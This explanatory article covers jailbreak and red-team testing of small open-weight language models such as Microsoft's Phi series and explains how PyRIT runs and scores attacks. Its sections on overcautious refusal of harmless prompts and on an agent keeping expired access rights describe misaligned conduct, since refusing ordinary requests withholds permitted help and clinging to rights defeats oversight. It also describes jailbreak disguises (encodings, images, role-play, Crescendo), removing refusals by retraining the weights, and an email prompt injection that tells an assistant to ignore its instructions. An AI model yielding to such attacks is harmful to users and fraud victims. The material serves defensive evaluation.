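# Testing small open-weight language models for jailbreaks before release, and how it differs from testing products

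## Small open-weight models, jailbreaks, and the difference between a model and a product

Jailbreak testing means sending a language model hostile prompts to find out how often, and with what disguises, they get answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers of small open-weight models do this before release because they can't control the model afterwards. A finished product built on such a model needs different testing because it faces different attackers and can fail in different ways.

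### Small models and open weights

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. A small language model has few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or one graphics card, which currently means up to about 15 billion. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

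Microsoft's Phi series is the best-documented example. Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024 in sizes including 3.8 billion parameters (Phi-3-mini), 7 billion (Phi-3-small) and 14 billion (Phi-3-medium), according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), its report on making the models safer. At two bytes per parameter, Phi-3-mini takes up about 7.6 gigabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter, a common practice, reduces that to about 1.9 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The newest Phi release appears to be a 15-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text. It came out on 4 March 2026, according to *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), Microsoft's model card (the data sheet a developer publishes with a model).

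Running a small model on a device is attractive because no data has to leave it. Microsoft's *One year of Phi* (2025) describes Phi Silica, a variant that ships with certain Windows PCs and lets the Outlook mail program summarise text offline. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) sets out Microsoft's plan to replace Phi Silica in Windows with Aion Instruct, a new model of 2.3 billion parameters. The practice of putting small models inside everyday software is continuing, even though the Phi name may be fading.

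### Safety post-training and refusal

The main training run teaches a model to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Safety post-training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests or handle them in some other way. For the Phi family, Microsoft lists supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from human ratings of answers.

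This training makes "I can't help with that" more probable than the forbidden answer for prompts that resemble those in the training data. No separate mechanism blocks the answer, so a prompt that looks different enough may not trigger a refusal.

Models can also refuse harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, but nobody would use it. XSTest, a public set of 200 prompts that most general-purpose models should refuse and 250 harmless ones that they should answer, measures both kinds of error. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused fewer of each, 79.0% and 12.4%. The older Phi-2 refused 1.5% of the unsafe prompts, or three out of 200, which suggests that a capable model refuses very little by default. Microsoft describes a trade-off between the two errors,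 but the trade-off varies a good deal in its own results. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the comparison refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

### Direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use "jailbreak" for any harmful output. It helps to keep three situations apart.

A direct harmful request states its purpose openly, as when someone asks for a message that will trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details. If the model writes it, the safety training was missing or did not cover the case, and the model has not been jailbroken.

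A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker may put the request inside a piece of fiction, encode it, or make it at the end of a long conversation that began innocently. Static attacks use wording fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks change in response to the model's answers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple disguise that worked on a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they laid the malicious instructions over a picture.

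In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads during an ordinary task, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, language models often struggle to tell instructions from data. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user is usually the victim and may have asked only for a summary. The injected instructions also need not ask for anything that safety training covers.

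People in the field use these terms more loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the hidden-email attack a "cross-prompt injection attack" and file the picture case above under "LLM Prompt Injection", a heading from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Under the stricter definitions, the picture case is a jailbreak, because the person who sent the picture was the one who wanted the forbidden answer.

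### Red teaming, benchmarks and success rates

In red teaming, testers act as attackers or vulnerable users to find failures. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules for comparing models. For example, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives chat systems grades like "Good" and "Very Good". The fixed set makes the comparison fair, but, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, it can only measure kinds of harm someone had already thought of.

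Both activities can produce an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. These two rates can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests in ten disguises, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts work. The rate per attempt is 5%, but if those 50 successes fall on 40 different requests, the rate per request is 40%.

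A jailbreak test also needs a judge to decide which answers count as harmful. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another language model. Microsoft often reports a defect rate instead of a success rate, meaning the share of answers whose harm is scored at or above a stated severity. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* uses GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI, to score harmful content from 0 to 7. Phi-3-mini had a defect rate of 12.3% in the jailbreak scenario, where any score above zero counted as a defect, and 0.7% when asked to continue a harmful text, where only scores of 3 or higher counted. Because the thresholds differ, the two rates do not show which scenario was more dangerous.

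### Why publication is the decisive moment

Before publishing a model, a developer works with release candidates, which are versions it will publish if they pass the remaining tests. The developer can train a candidate further as often as it likes, as Microsoft did over several rounds with Phi-3.

Publication ends that. A downloaded model is a set of files, and it goes on working whatever its maker does later. If a tester finds a serious jailbreak a month after release, Microsoft can take the page down or put up a corrected version, but it has no means of reaching the copies on other people's disks. Those copies can multiply, too. Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and pass it on, and its page on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, showed 72,268 downloads in a single month in mid-2026. (Downloads are not people, since one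 automated script can account for many, but the number of surviving copies is surely large.)

When someone runs a model on a private laptop, there is also no provider to see their questions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen inputs and outputs, keep logs, and detect and close an account that has sent four hundred versions of the same question. In the model card for its 2026 model, Microsoft "highly" recommends that developers add a filtering service, and tells them to put extra safeguards into their applications for high-risk uses. Microsoft also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence, so this is advice, and a person who wants harmful answers will ignore it.

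Microsoft can replace a model in software it maintains. Al-Joundi expects that most app developers won't have to do anything when Aion Instruct replaces Phi Silica in Windows, because Microsoft will make the change itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that Microsoft has also built the model into its Edge browser and published its weights under the MIT licence. If someone finds a serious flaw in the model, Microsoft can fix it in Edge and Windows, but it can't recall or fix the copies people have already downloaded.

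How much the permanence matters depends on what the model can help people do. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect a small model to have only rudimentary knowledge of subjects such as chemical or biological weapons. Fraud and harassment, however, require much less expertise.

### One model in two settings

Microsoft's red team sorts the things it tests into "models" and "systems", and calls both "products". Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that the models typically sit on a cloud endpoint, an address to which a tester can send prompts, while the systems build models into copilots, plugins and other applications. For comparing tests, it is more useful to reserve "product" for a finished application that combines a model with filters, instructions, data sources, tools and ordinary software, and to call the model alone the "bare model". These categories match Microsoft's closely but not exactly,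 because a cloud endpoint still has an operator who could watch the traffic.

Imagine a model of 4 billion parameters whose developer has trained it to refuse to help with fraud. A stranger downloads it. He can attack:

- **The refusals**, by writing prompts, with as many tries as he has patience for.
- **The text around the prompt.** A chat application normally adds standing instructions that the user does not control. Here he writes everything the model reads, and can even write the opening words of its answer and let it carry on from there.
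- **The weights.** He can train the model further until it stops refusing. He can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, a method that typically needs full access to the model.

The download contains no mailbox or other users' data. The attacker is the only user, and the person harmed is someone else who opens a fraudulent message.

Now a software company puts the same model into an assistant that summarises email. The company writes the standing instructions, adds a filter, connects the mailbox and displays the result. An attacker has more to aim at:

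- **The box where the user types**, which is open to the same jailbreaks, though the filter may now catch some of them.
- **The incoming mail.** Anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model.
- **The company's instructions and its filter**, either of which may have gaps.
- **The mailbox**, and any tools the assistant has, such as searching old messages or sending new ones.
- **The ordinary software**: the login, the storage, the code that turns a web address in a summary into something the user can click.

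Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes email. A scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. The user asks for a summary, sees the link in a place she trusts, and clicks it. Depending on where it leads, she may lose data or install malware.

That attack may never trigger the model's refusals. Safety training does not teach a model to withhold a summary because it contains a link, so a model that resisted every jailbreak in a test could still fail here. The company may be able to fix the problem without changing the model, for instance by removing links from summaries. A fraudster who wants a well-written scam letter, however, has little reason to use the email assistant when he can download the model and work on it in private.

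### Two views and three disputed questions

Some people favour broad-coverage testing, which means automatically testing the bare model with many harmful requests, many disguises and repeated tries. They want this done before release, while the developer can still change every copy. Others favour product-level probing, which starts from a harm that matters in one product and looks for any route to it. Supporters of the two approaches overlap. Microsoft's red team, for example, tested the Phi-3 candidates at scale and also argues for starting from the harm. The disagreement is mostly over where effort does the most good and what conclusions each kind of result supports.

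Three questions run through that disagreement:

1. Do attack success rates measure what people take them to measure, given how much depends on the prompts, the number of tries and the judge?
2. Are small models easier to jailbreak than large ones?
3. Does a result for the bare model still hold once other people have trained it further, compressed it or built it into something else?

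## How a broad jailbreak test is run and counted

In a broad jailbreak test, a tester takes a list of harmful requests, sends each one to the model in many disguises and several times, and counts the harmful answers. This produces so many prompts and answers that software has to send the prompts and read most of the answers. In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, an open-source program for this work (Microsoft, 2024). Its parts correspond closely to the steps of the test.

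### One request on its way through PyRIT

A broad jailbreak test starts with a dataset, which is a list of requests sorted by kind of harm. One example is the request for a message that will trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details. PyRIT has lists for hate, violence, sexual content, harassment, misinformation, scams, malware and leaks of private data, among others. Testers can add their own or load a public collection such as HarmBench, but the test will miss any harm that isn't in the dataset.

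A converter then disguises the request. Some converters are mechanical and turn the text into Morse code or Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), reverse the characters, or swap letters for symbols that look similar. Others use a language model, for instance to translate the request or move it into the past tense. Microsoft also describes converters that rephrase a prompt in a hundred ways or lay it over an image. Testers can stack converters, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve converters make 132 ordered pairs, and trying every pair on 300 requests, five times each, would take 198,000 answers, so testers have to choose what to run.

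The disguised request goes to a target, which is whatever receives the prompt. Before a release, the target should be the release candidate with nothing in front of it. Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, ran an automated scan on a sample shopping assistant that answers questions from a product database. When the assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but Microsoft's content filter had caught many of them, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do alone.

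In PyRIT, an "attack" is the component that manages delivery (an "orchestrator" in older documentation). The simplest attack sends one message. A multi-turn attack such as Crescendo opens with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden one. Often a second language model acts as the attacker, writing each new message based on the target's last answer and the judge's score for it. In the "tree of attacks" method, the attacking model tries several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. The success rate from such a test depends on the attacking model as well as the target, and PyRIT includes a test that compares different attackers.

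The tester also repeats each prompt in fresh conversations, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. It may refuse a request four times and write the scam message on the fifth. With the randomness switched off, the repeats would mostly reproduce the first answer.

The judge, which PyRIT calls a scorer, then scores each answer. It can return a yes or no, a grade on a scale, or a category, and it can use a language model, a commercial content filter or the tester's own rule. Testers need to know exactly what the scorer measures. Whether a model refused is easier to determine than whether it helped, but a model can fail to help without refusing, for example by giving a fraudster a rambling reply about online banking.

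PyRIT stores every conversation and score in a database, so people can check the verdicts. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the guide to a scanning service built on PyRIT, warns that scoring by language models can vary and produce false alarms, and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them. In Fox's scan, for example, the shopping assistant recommended a navigation device in response to a disguised request for how to make a gun, and the judge marked this as a successful attack. People should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, since there are usually far more of them and even a low rate of missed harm can add up to many harmful answers.

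### What the tools can do now

PyRIT began as a set of separate components and has become more like a ready-made test suite. Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, a profile of the tool, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. Testers can now start a whole test with one command by running a "scenario", which combines datasets, attacks and a judge. Microsoft's *Scenarios*, written for a development version before 1.0, lists ten scenarios, including ones for scams, malware and how a model treats people in a mental health crisis. People who want to conduct the attack themselves can use a graphical interface, CoPyRIT.

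Most scenarios first send every request without any disguise, as a baseline. If the model writes the scam message when asked plainly, the developer can't attribute a later success with Morse code to the disguise.

By default, however, most of the scenarios take at most four requests from each dataset, so one that draws on seven datasets tries at most 28. That is enough for a quick look at a model, but a developer who wants broad coverage has to raise the limit.

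NVIDIA's garak, the best-known comparable tool, is also free and works more like a conventional security scanner. A tester points it at a model, and it runs "probes" for known weaknesses and checks the answers with matching "detectors". It takes less setup than PyRIT, but PyRIT gives the tester more control over long conversations and combinations of disguises. The two tools overlap more than they used to. One PyRIT scenario copies garak's encoding probe, in which the tester asks a model to decode a hidden slur or piece of web code and checks whether the model repeats it. Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 added more techniques from garak.

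Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent packages PyRIT for companies that don't want to assemble a test themselves. It supplies the harmful requests, an attacking model and a judge, and uses PyRIT to disguise the requests. Microsoft's mid-2025 instructions allowed up to 100 requests in each of four categories: violence, hate and unfairness, sexual content, and self-harm. The service has since added categories such as copyrighted text and insecure code. In November 2025, Microsoft extended it to AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and take actions (Microsoft, 2025). These features were in public preview, Microsoft's label for software it still considers unfinished. For small models, the most relevant addition may be a way to scan models running on a user's own device, reported in *Microsoft makes Foundry Local generally available, extends AI Red Teaming Agent* (The AI Wire, 2026), a news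 site's summary of a Microsoft post. According to that summary, the model runs locally, but Microsoft's servers still write the attacks and score the answers.

### Two ways to count the same answers

Suppose a tester has *n* requests and makes *m* attempts at each, where *m* is the number of disguises times the number of repeats. Let *y* be 1 when the judge marks an answer as harmful and 0 when it doesn't, with *i* numbering the requests and *j* the attempts at each. The success rate per attempt is

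$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}$$

and the success rate per request is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{request}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, y_{ij}$$

The "max" in the second formula is 1 if at least one attempt at the request worked, however many others failed.

With 300 requests, 12 disguises and 5 repeats, the tester collects 18,000 answers, 60 for each request. If the judge marks 540 of them as harmful, the rate per attempt is 3%. If those 540 answers fall on 90 different requests, the rate per request is 30%. Both figures are correct. An attempt picked at random from the test had a 3% chance of working, and someone who made all 60 attempts at every request would have got a harmful answer to 30% of the requests.

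The share of requests that failed at least once, 30%, can't be worked out from the 3% failure rate per attempt. The 540 harmful answers could have come from as few as 9 requests that failed on all 60 attempts, which would be 3% of requests, or they could have been spread across all 300. If every attempt had the same independent 3% chance of failing, about 84% of requests would have failed at least once. Only 30% did, which shows that the failures were concentrated in 90 requests that failed an average of six times each, while the other 210 never failed. The developer should look for what those 90 have in common.

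Adding weak attacks also lowers the rate per attempt. If the tester adds twelve more disguises and none of them works, there are still 540 harmful answers, but now out of 36,000. The rate per attempt drops to 1.5% although the model hasn't changed, while the rate per request stays at 30%. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent calculates its success rate as successful attacks divided by all attacks, so its figures are rates per attempt and depend on how many weak attacks the tester included.

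Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* includes a sample run that tested a GPT-4o model with seven requests. PyRIT printed an "overall success rate" of 46%, but the detailed log shows that six of the 14 disguised attempts succeeded, or 43%. Each success was on a different request, so the success rate per request was 86% (six of seven). PyRIT calculated the 46% from 28 records: the 14 disguised attempts, seven undisguised tries, and seven summary entries, one for each request. This counted every disguised success twice. In that run, "success" meant only that the model had not refused.

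That run used an adaptive scenario rather than the fixed grid of the 18,000-answer example. PyRIT first tries each technique in turn, then picks whichever has worked best so far, except that by default it chooses at random 20% of the time. It stops working on a request after the first success, which saves money but makes the rate per attempt depend on the stopping rule. An adaptive run and a fixed grid can give different rates per attempt for the same model, so a developer comparing two release candidates should use the same method for both.

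Broken attempts can also distort the count, though this is a smaller problem. PyRIT can record a success, a failure, an undetermined result or an error. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, treats an undetermined result as something a person must read and an error as no evidence about the target. If 3,000 of the 18,000 attempts had timed out, the 540 harmful answers would be 3.6% of the attempts that reached the model. Including the timeouts in the total would lower that to 3%, making the model look safer because of a bad connection.

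### How small chances add up

If one prompt has a probability *p* of getting a harmful answer each time, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th try, and a short script running a downloaded model on a laptop can make that many tries overnight.

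Testers rarely repeat a prompt that often. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, a tester who runs it five times would see one only about one time in twenty. Even if each of the 60 attempts at a request had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the tester would see none 55% of the time and would record the request as safe.

The formula applies when one particular prompt has the same chance of succeeding on every try, so it can't be used with an average over a whole test. A model might always answer one harmful request in a hundred and never answer the other 99. Its average is also 1%, but repeating the requests gains the attacker nothing, because each one gets the same result every time. Repetition can therefore help an attacker much more with one model than with another that has the same average. To show the difference, a tester can report the share of harmful requests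 the model answered within one try, within ten and within a hundred.

### What a clean result means

A tester who makes 3,000 tries and finds no harmful answer hasn't shown that the rate is zero. The usual approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before such a clean run became surprising. With "surprising" set at a probability of 5%, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$$

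When 3,000 tries produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is just under 0.001, or 0.1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same figure, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.) If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of tests like this one would have produced a failure. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million similar conversations. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 tries without a failure can't establish that.

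Small tests leave much more uncertainty. Fox also scanned the shopping assistant with a model of 3 billion parameters, and none of the 16 attacks in the hate category succeeded. By the same calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Three thousand tries could be 3,000 different requests, or 50 requests, each tried 5 times in each of 12 disguises. In the second case, the 60 attempts at one request may well all get the same result, because a model that has learned to refuse a topic tends to refuse it in several disguises. If they always did, the tester would have only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound for the next request of the same kind would be about 6%. Readers can't tell which case applies if a report gives only "0 out of 3,000". The bound also assumes that the judge would have noticed a failure.

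### Why the bound does not cover new attacks

An estimate for "a million similar conversations" covers only conversations like those in the test. A poll of 3,000 people can describe a whole country if the pollster picks them at random. Testers can't sample attackers' prompts this way because no list of them exists, and attackers will write many of them after the release. Testers instead draw on public collections and published techniques. The developer may have trained the model on the same ones, which would make it unusually likely to refuse the test prompts.

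Attackers also drop the wordings that fail and share the ones that work, so a single successful disguise can end up in most of the hostile prompts a model receives. Suppose a model resists all 3,000 attempts in a test that uses twelve disguises, and a month later someone posts a thirteenth that works half the time. If 10,000 people try it once each, they will get about 5,000 harmful answers. The tester calculated the 0.1% bound correctly, but it applied only to prompts chosen the same way as those in the test.

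The mismatch can also make a result look worse than it is. Microsoft's guide to the AI Red Teaming Agent notes that its runs contain only hostile users. A 3% success rate per attempt therefore doesn't mean that 3% of users will see something harmful. If one conversation in a thousand were hostile and attackers did as well as the testers, 30 conversations in a million would produce something harmful. Nobody can measure the share of hostile conversations for a model that runs on private computers, so developers have no sound way to forecast harm from a test result. The result is more reliable for comparing the newest release candidate with the last one, using the same prompts and the same judge.

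### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A developer can lower all of these rates by making the model refuse more, so a tester should also run harmless requests, as Microsoft did with Phi-3. The judge that detects refusals can score both the harmful and harmless sets, but a refusal counts as an error in the harmless set.

Putting the harmless requests through the same disguises helps testers interpret the results. A model that has learned to refuse anything in Base64 will do very well on the encoded half of a jailbreak test, but it will also refuse to help a programmer decode a setting in a file. Some small models may look safe only because they can't read Morse code. If a model also fails to answer a harmless question in Morse code, the tester knows not to credit its safety training.

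Suppose further training cuts the rate per request from 30% to 10%, but refusals in a set of 300 harmless requests rise from 12 (4%) to 75 (25%). Some developers would publish that version and others would keep working on it. A developer who had measured only the rate per request wouldn't know that refusals of harmless requests had risen.

### Where PyRIT stops

PyRIT tests what a model says, which is only part of what can go wrong when a model also acts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an industry group's assessment, concludes that PyRIT does not run or control real autonomous agents. PyRIT also doesn't execute an agent's tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its permissions. (The assessment adds that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, which is hard to square with the ready-made scenarios in Microsoft's own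 documentation.)

One test the Alliance proposes concerns an agent that receives higher access rights for a short time and then tries to keep them. With PyRIT, a tester can describe this situation to the model, ask it to open a restricted database after the rights have expired, and record whether it agrees. The rights exist only in the text of the conversation, so if the model agrees, the tester still doesn't know whether a real database would have granted it access.

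The AI Red Teaming Agent goes somewhat further, because Microsoft's Foundry platform hosts the agent under test and the scan also examines what the agent's tools return. However, those tools are stand-ins that return invented data and don't simulate the effects of real actions. Several of the tests also consist of a single message in English. These limits don't matter much for a bare model before release, which has no tools to misuse, but they start to matter when someone connects the model to a tool such as a mailbox.

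## The case for testing the bare model widely before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know how people will use them. One person may build a homework helper, another an email assistant, and a third may run the bare model on a laptop and ask it for scam letters. Microsoft acknowledges in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* that it has not designed or evaluated its models for every use that others might find. No developer could do so, because many of those uses don't exist yet at release.

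All of these uses share the same model, including its tendency to refuse some requests and answer others. Supporters of broad-coverage testing conclude that the developer should test the model for as many kinds of harm as it can before release, while it can still change every copy.

Testing early also saves work. Suppose a model writes scam letters whenever the request arrives in Base64, and a hundred companies build on it. The developer can find the weakness once, while each company would have to find and block it separately, and a small firm that only wanted a summariser might never look for it. If someone runs the model without a product around it, no later test will catch what the developer missed.

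OpenAI followed this reasoning with gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models for sorting content according to a written policy. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it doesn't intend the models for chat but tested them in chat anyway, because anyone who downloads an open model can use it that way.

The argument holds only if the model's behaviour carries over to some degree into what people build from it, which is disputed, though a model that passes need not be safe in every product. Wide testing must also find weaknesses that the developer would otherwise have released with the model. Microsoft's reports on its Phi models offer unusually detailed evidence on this second point.

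### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft prepared Phi-3 for release in 2024 with what it calls a "break-fix" cycle, which has five stages:

1. The training team collects safety data. For Phi-3 it took public datasets, improved them (partly by having GPT-4 write new answers), and added examples of its own.
2. It trains the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers.
3. It runs safety benchmarks and other checks on the resulting versions and picks release candidates.
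4. An independent red team attacks the candidates.
5. Microsoft lists the weaknesses that the benchmarks and the red team have exposed, and uses the list to plan the next round of data.

Microsoft repeated this loop several times. The training team also ran a shorter loop between the second and third stages. It trained versions on different mixtures of data, compared them, and passed only a shortlist to the red team. It tracked the general quality of the answers throughout, to make sure that safety training wasn't making the model worse at other tasks. When the red team reported a weakness, the training team wrote examples to correct it.

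The red team worked separately from the people who trained the model. It took its list of harms from Microsoft's company-wide Responsible AI Standard, and that list did not necessarily match the harms in the training data. This was a good decision, because a team that tests only for the harms it has trained a model to avoid will probably get a reassuring result and learn very little from it.

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in Microsoft's paper on PyRIT, report that the red team worked for six weeks and covered 15 kinds of harm, including phishing, election misinformation, hate speech, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team prepared datasets of hundreds of prompts, some paired with images for the vision models.

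### Two attackers, each with two ways of attacking

The red team planned its tests around two imagined attackers. The "low-skilled adversary" is a typical chatbot user who asks directly for something harmful. The "intermediate adversary" knows some published tricks for getting around safety training. The team tested each attacker in single messages and in longer conversations, which gave four scenarios.

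| | Single message | Conversation (5 or 8 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Plain requests in English, which PyRIT sent in bulk | Requests for harmful content, with GPT-4 playing the attacker through PyRIT |
| Intermediate adversary | The same requests in common encodings or inside public jailbreaks, again through PyRIT | Human testers led the model step by step towards the harmful request |

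Software therefore did most of the testing in three of the four scenarios. The judge had separate instructions for each kind of harm, and in the automated conversations it checked at every turn whether the attacker had succeeded. People reviewed the scores and corrected mistakes. In the manual scenario, a tester might get the model to answer "yes" to a series of prompts before making the harmful request, or use a strategy like Crescendo.

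Microsoft's two accounts of this work differ on translation. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list translation into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, among the intermediate adversary's tricks. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* says the red team tested Phi-3 in English and doesn't list translation among the tricks. It's unclear whether the red team checked if a request Phi-3 refused in English would have worked in a language such as Zulu.

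Neither account includes a highly skilled attacker. Microsoft chose its two adversaries to reflect the most common ways users get harmful content out of models. That choice makes sense for a chatbot on a company's servers, but none of the four scenarios covers an attacker who retrains the model or uses its weights to calculate an effective prompt.

### What the benchmarks measured

Microsoft's published jailbreak rates for Phi-3 come from an automated benchmark, not from the red team. In this benchmark, GPT-4 simulates a hostile user over several turns and then grades the answers for harm. The table combines the jailbreak results with those from XSTest, a public set of unsafe and harmless prompts.

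| Model | Jailbreak defect rate | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 15.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 12.3% | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 10.7% | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 11.1% | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 15.6% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma (7B) | 11.4% | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 13.0% | 81.5% | 2.4% |

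Microsoft describes the Phi-3 results as better than or comparable to those of its rivals, which is fair. But it doesn't report how many conversations it ran, so readers can't tell which differences are real. If it ran 1,000 independent conversations with each model, two models would have to differ by about 2.8 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Phi-3-small would then have done clearly better than Phi-2, but none of the Phi-3 models would differ reliably from Gemma or Llama 3.

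Phi-2 refused almost nothing on XSTest and Phi-3-small refused almost every unsafe prompt, yet their jailbreak defect rates are only 4.3 points apart. Mistral refused just 4% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but about 84% of its answers in the jailbreak scenario still counted as harmless. Many of the simulated conversations may never draw out anything harmful, even from a model with hardly any safety training. Or safety training that works on plain requests may do much less against a persistent user. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations, but either way the jailbreak rate is a poor guide to how much safety training a model has had.

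It also averages over very different harms. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, lists jailbreak topics that include child grooming, step-by-step illegal advice, violence against real people, popular conspiracy theories, and getting the model to reveal 100 words of its guidelines. Since any harm counts as a defect, two models could have the same rate even if one leaks its instructions and the other helps a child abuser.

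Some of the other benchmarks in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* don't measure harmful answers. ToxiGen, with about 274,000 prompts, tests whether a model can recognise hate speech. DecodingTrust is a collection of tests covering bias, privacy and similar topics, and Microsoft warns that its scores on them mostly show how well a model understands risks, not whether it behaves well.

### Did the cycle cut harmful output by 75%?

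Microsoft ran a set of its red team's prompts on Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle, and the models produced 75% less harmful content on average afterward. Microsoft takes this as evidence that the cycle works.

A 75% cut is relative, so it could mean a fall from 60% of answers to 15%, or from 8% to 2%. Microsoft plots the rates for several kinds of harm but reasonably warns that they are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. A bigger problem is that the training team built datasets specifically to correct the weaknesses the red team reported, and Microsoft doesn't state whether it kept the prompts behind the 75% figure out of that process.

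If the prompts went into the training data, the model may only have learned the right answers to them. If only similar examples went in, the result is more informative, but it still covers weaknesses that Microsoft had just worked on. To test the model against new attacks, the red team could have set aside, say, 300 prompts that the training team never saw or heard about, and used them only once, at the end.

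The choice of prompts could inflate the figure even without any training. Some prompts that succeed once would fail on a second try, so if the red team kept the prompts that had worked on an early candidate, their success rate would probably drop on a second run, even on the same candidate. Microsoft doesn't explain how it chose the prompts, so this may not have happened.

The comparison also can't show that repeating the cycle helped. Microsoft argues that several rounds removed many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can, but the chart only compares models with and without safety training. It includes no model that went through just one round, so the first round might have produced nearly all of the improvement.

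The safety training probably still had some effect. On XSTest, a public set of prompts that the red team didn't write, even Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the unsafe prompts, while Phi-2 refused 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect because Phi-2 is a different model, not Phi-3 before its safety training, but such a large gap is hard to explain if the training taught Phi-3 nothing. The cycle seems to have made Phi-3 much more likely to refuse the kinds of request that Microsoft had found. It is unknown how far the improvement extended to attacks that Microsoft hadn't found, which matters more for an open model.

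### What Microsoft did not publish

Readers also can't tell exactly how broad the testing was. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report "over a thousand prompts" across the 15 kinds of harm, and a thousand divided evenly would be about 67 for each. If none of 67 independent prompts on phishing had worked, the true success rate for similar prompts could still have been as high as about 4%. It's unclear whether the total counts each request once or every disguised version separately.

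Microsoft ran the same red-team tests on Gemma 7B, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B to compare Phi-3's risk with that of similar open models. It hasn't published those results. It also gives no success rates for the four scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether the human testers found problems that the automated attacks missed. Knowing that would help anyone deciding how much of the testing to automate.

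Microsoft didn't publish a pass mark or identify any result that would have made it delay or cancel the release. It used its evaluations to choose the best candidate, but the best of five candidates may still be too weak to publish. It defended the release partly by arguing that larger models and other public information were already available, an argument that would apply to almost any jailbreak rate. It did disclose a good deal about its testing methods, more than its later reports tend to.

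### Role-play in four languages

In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5, which was better at languages other than English. The red team tested one version, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. This version is larger than the small models in the family. Microsoft gives its size as 16 × 3.8 billion parameters, though its "mixture of experts" (MoE) design uses only some of them for each word. Few people had done this kind of testing in several languages before, so Microsoft had fluent speakers do it by hand.

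The testers translated the same direct requests into each language. They also wrapped requests the model normally refused in well-known jailbreaks, and tried long role-playing conversations, some with culturally specific settings. The model usually refused the direct requests and resisted the well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. But the role-play worked in all four, including English, and the model produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech.

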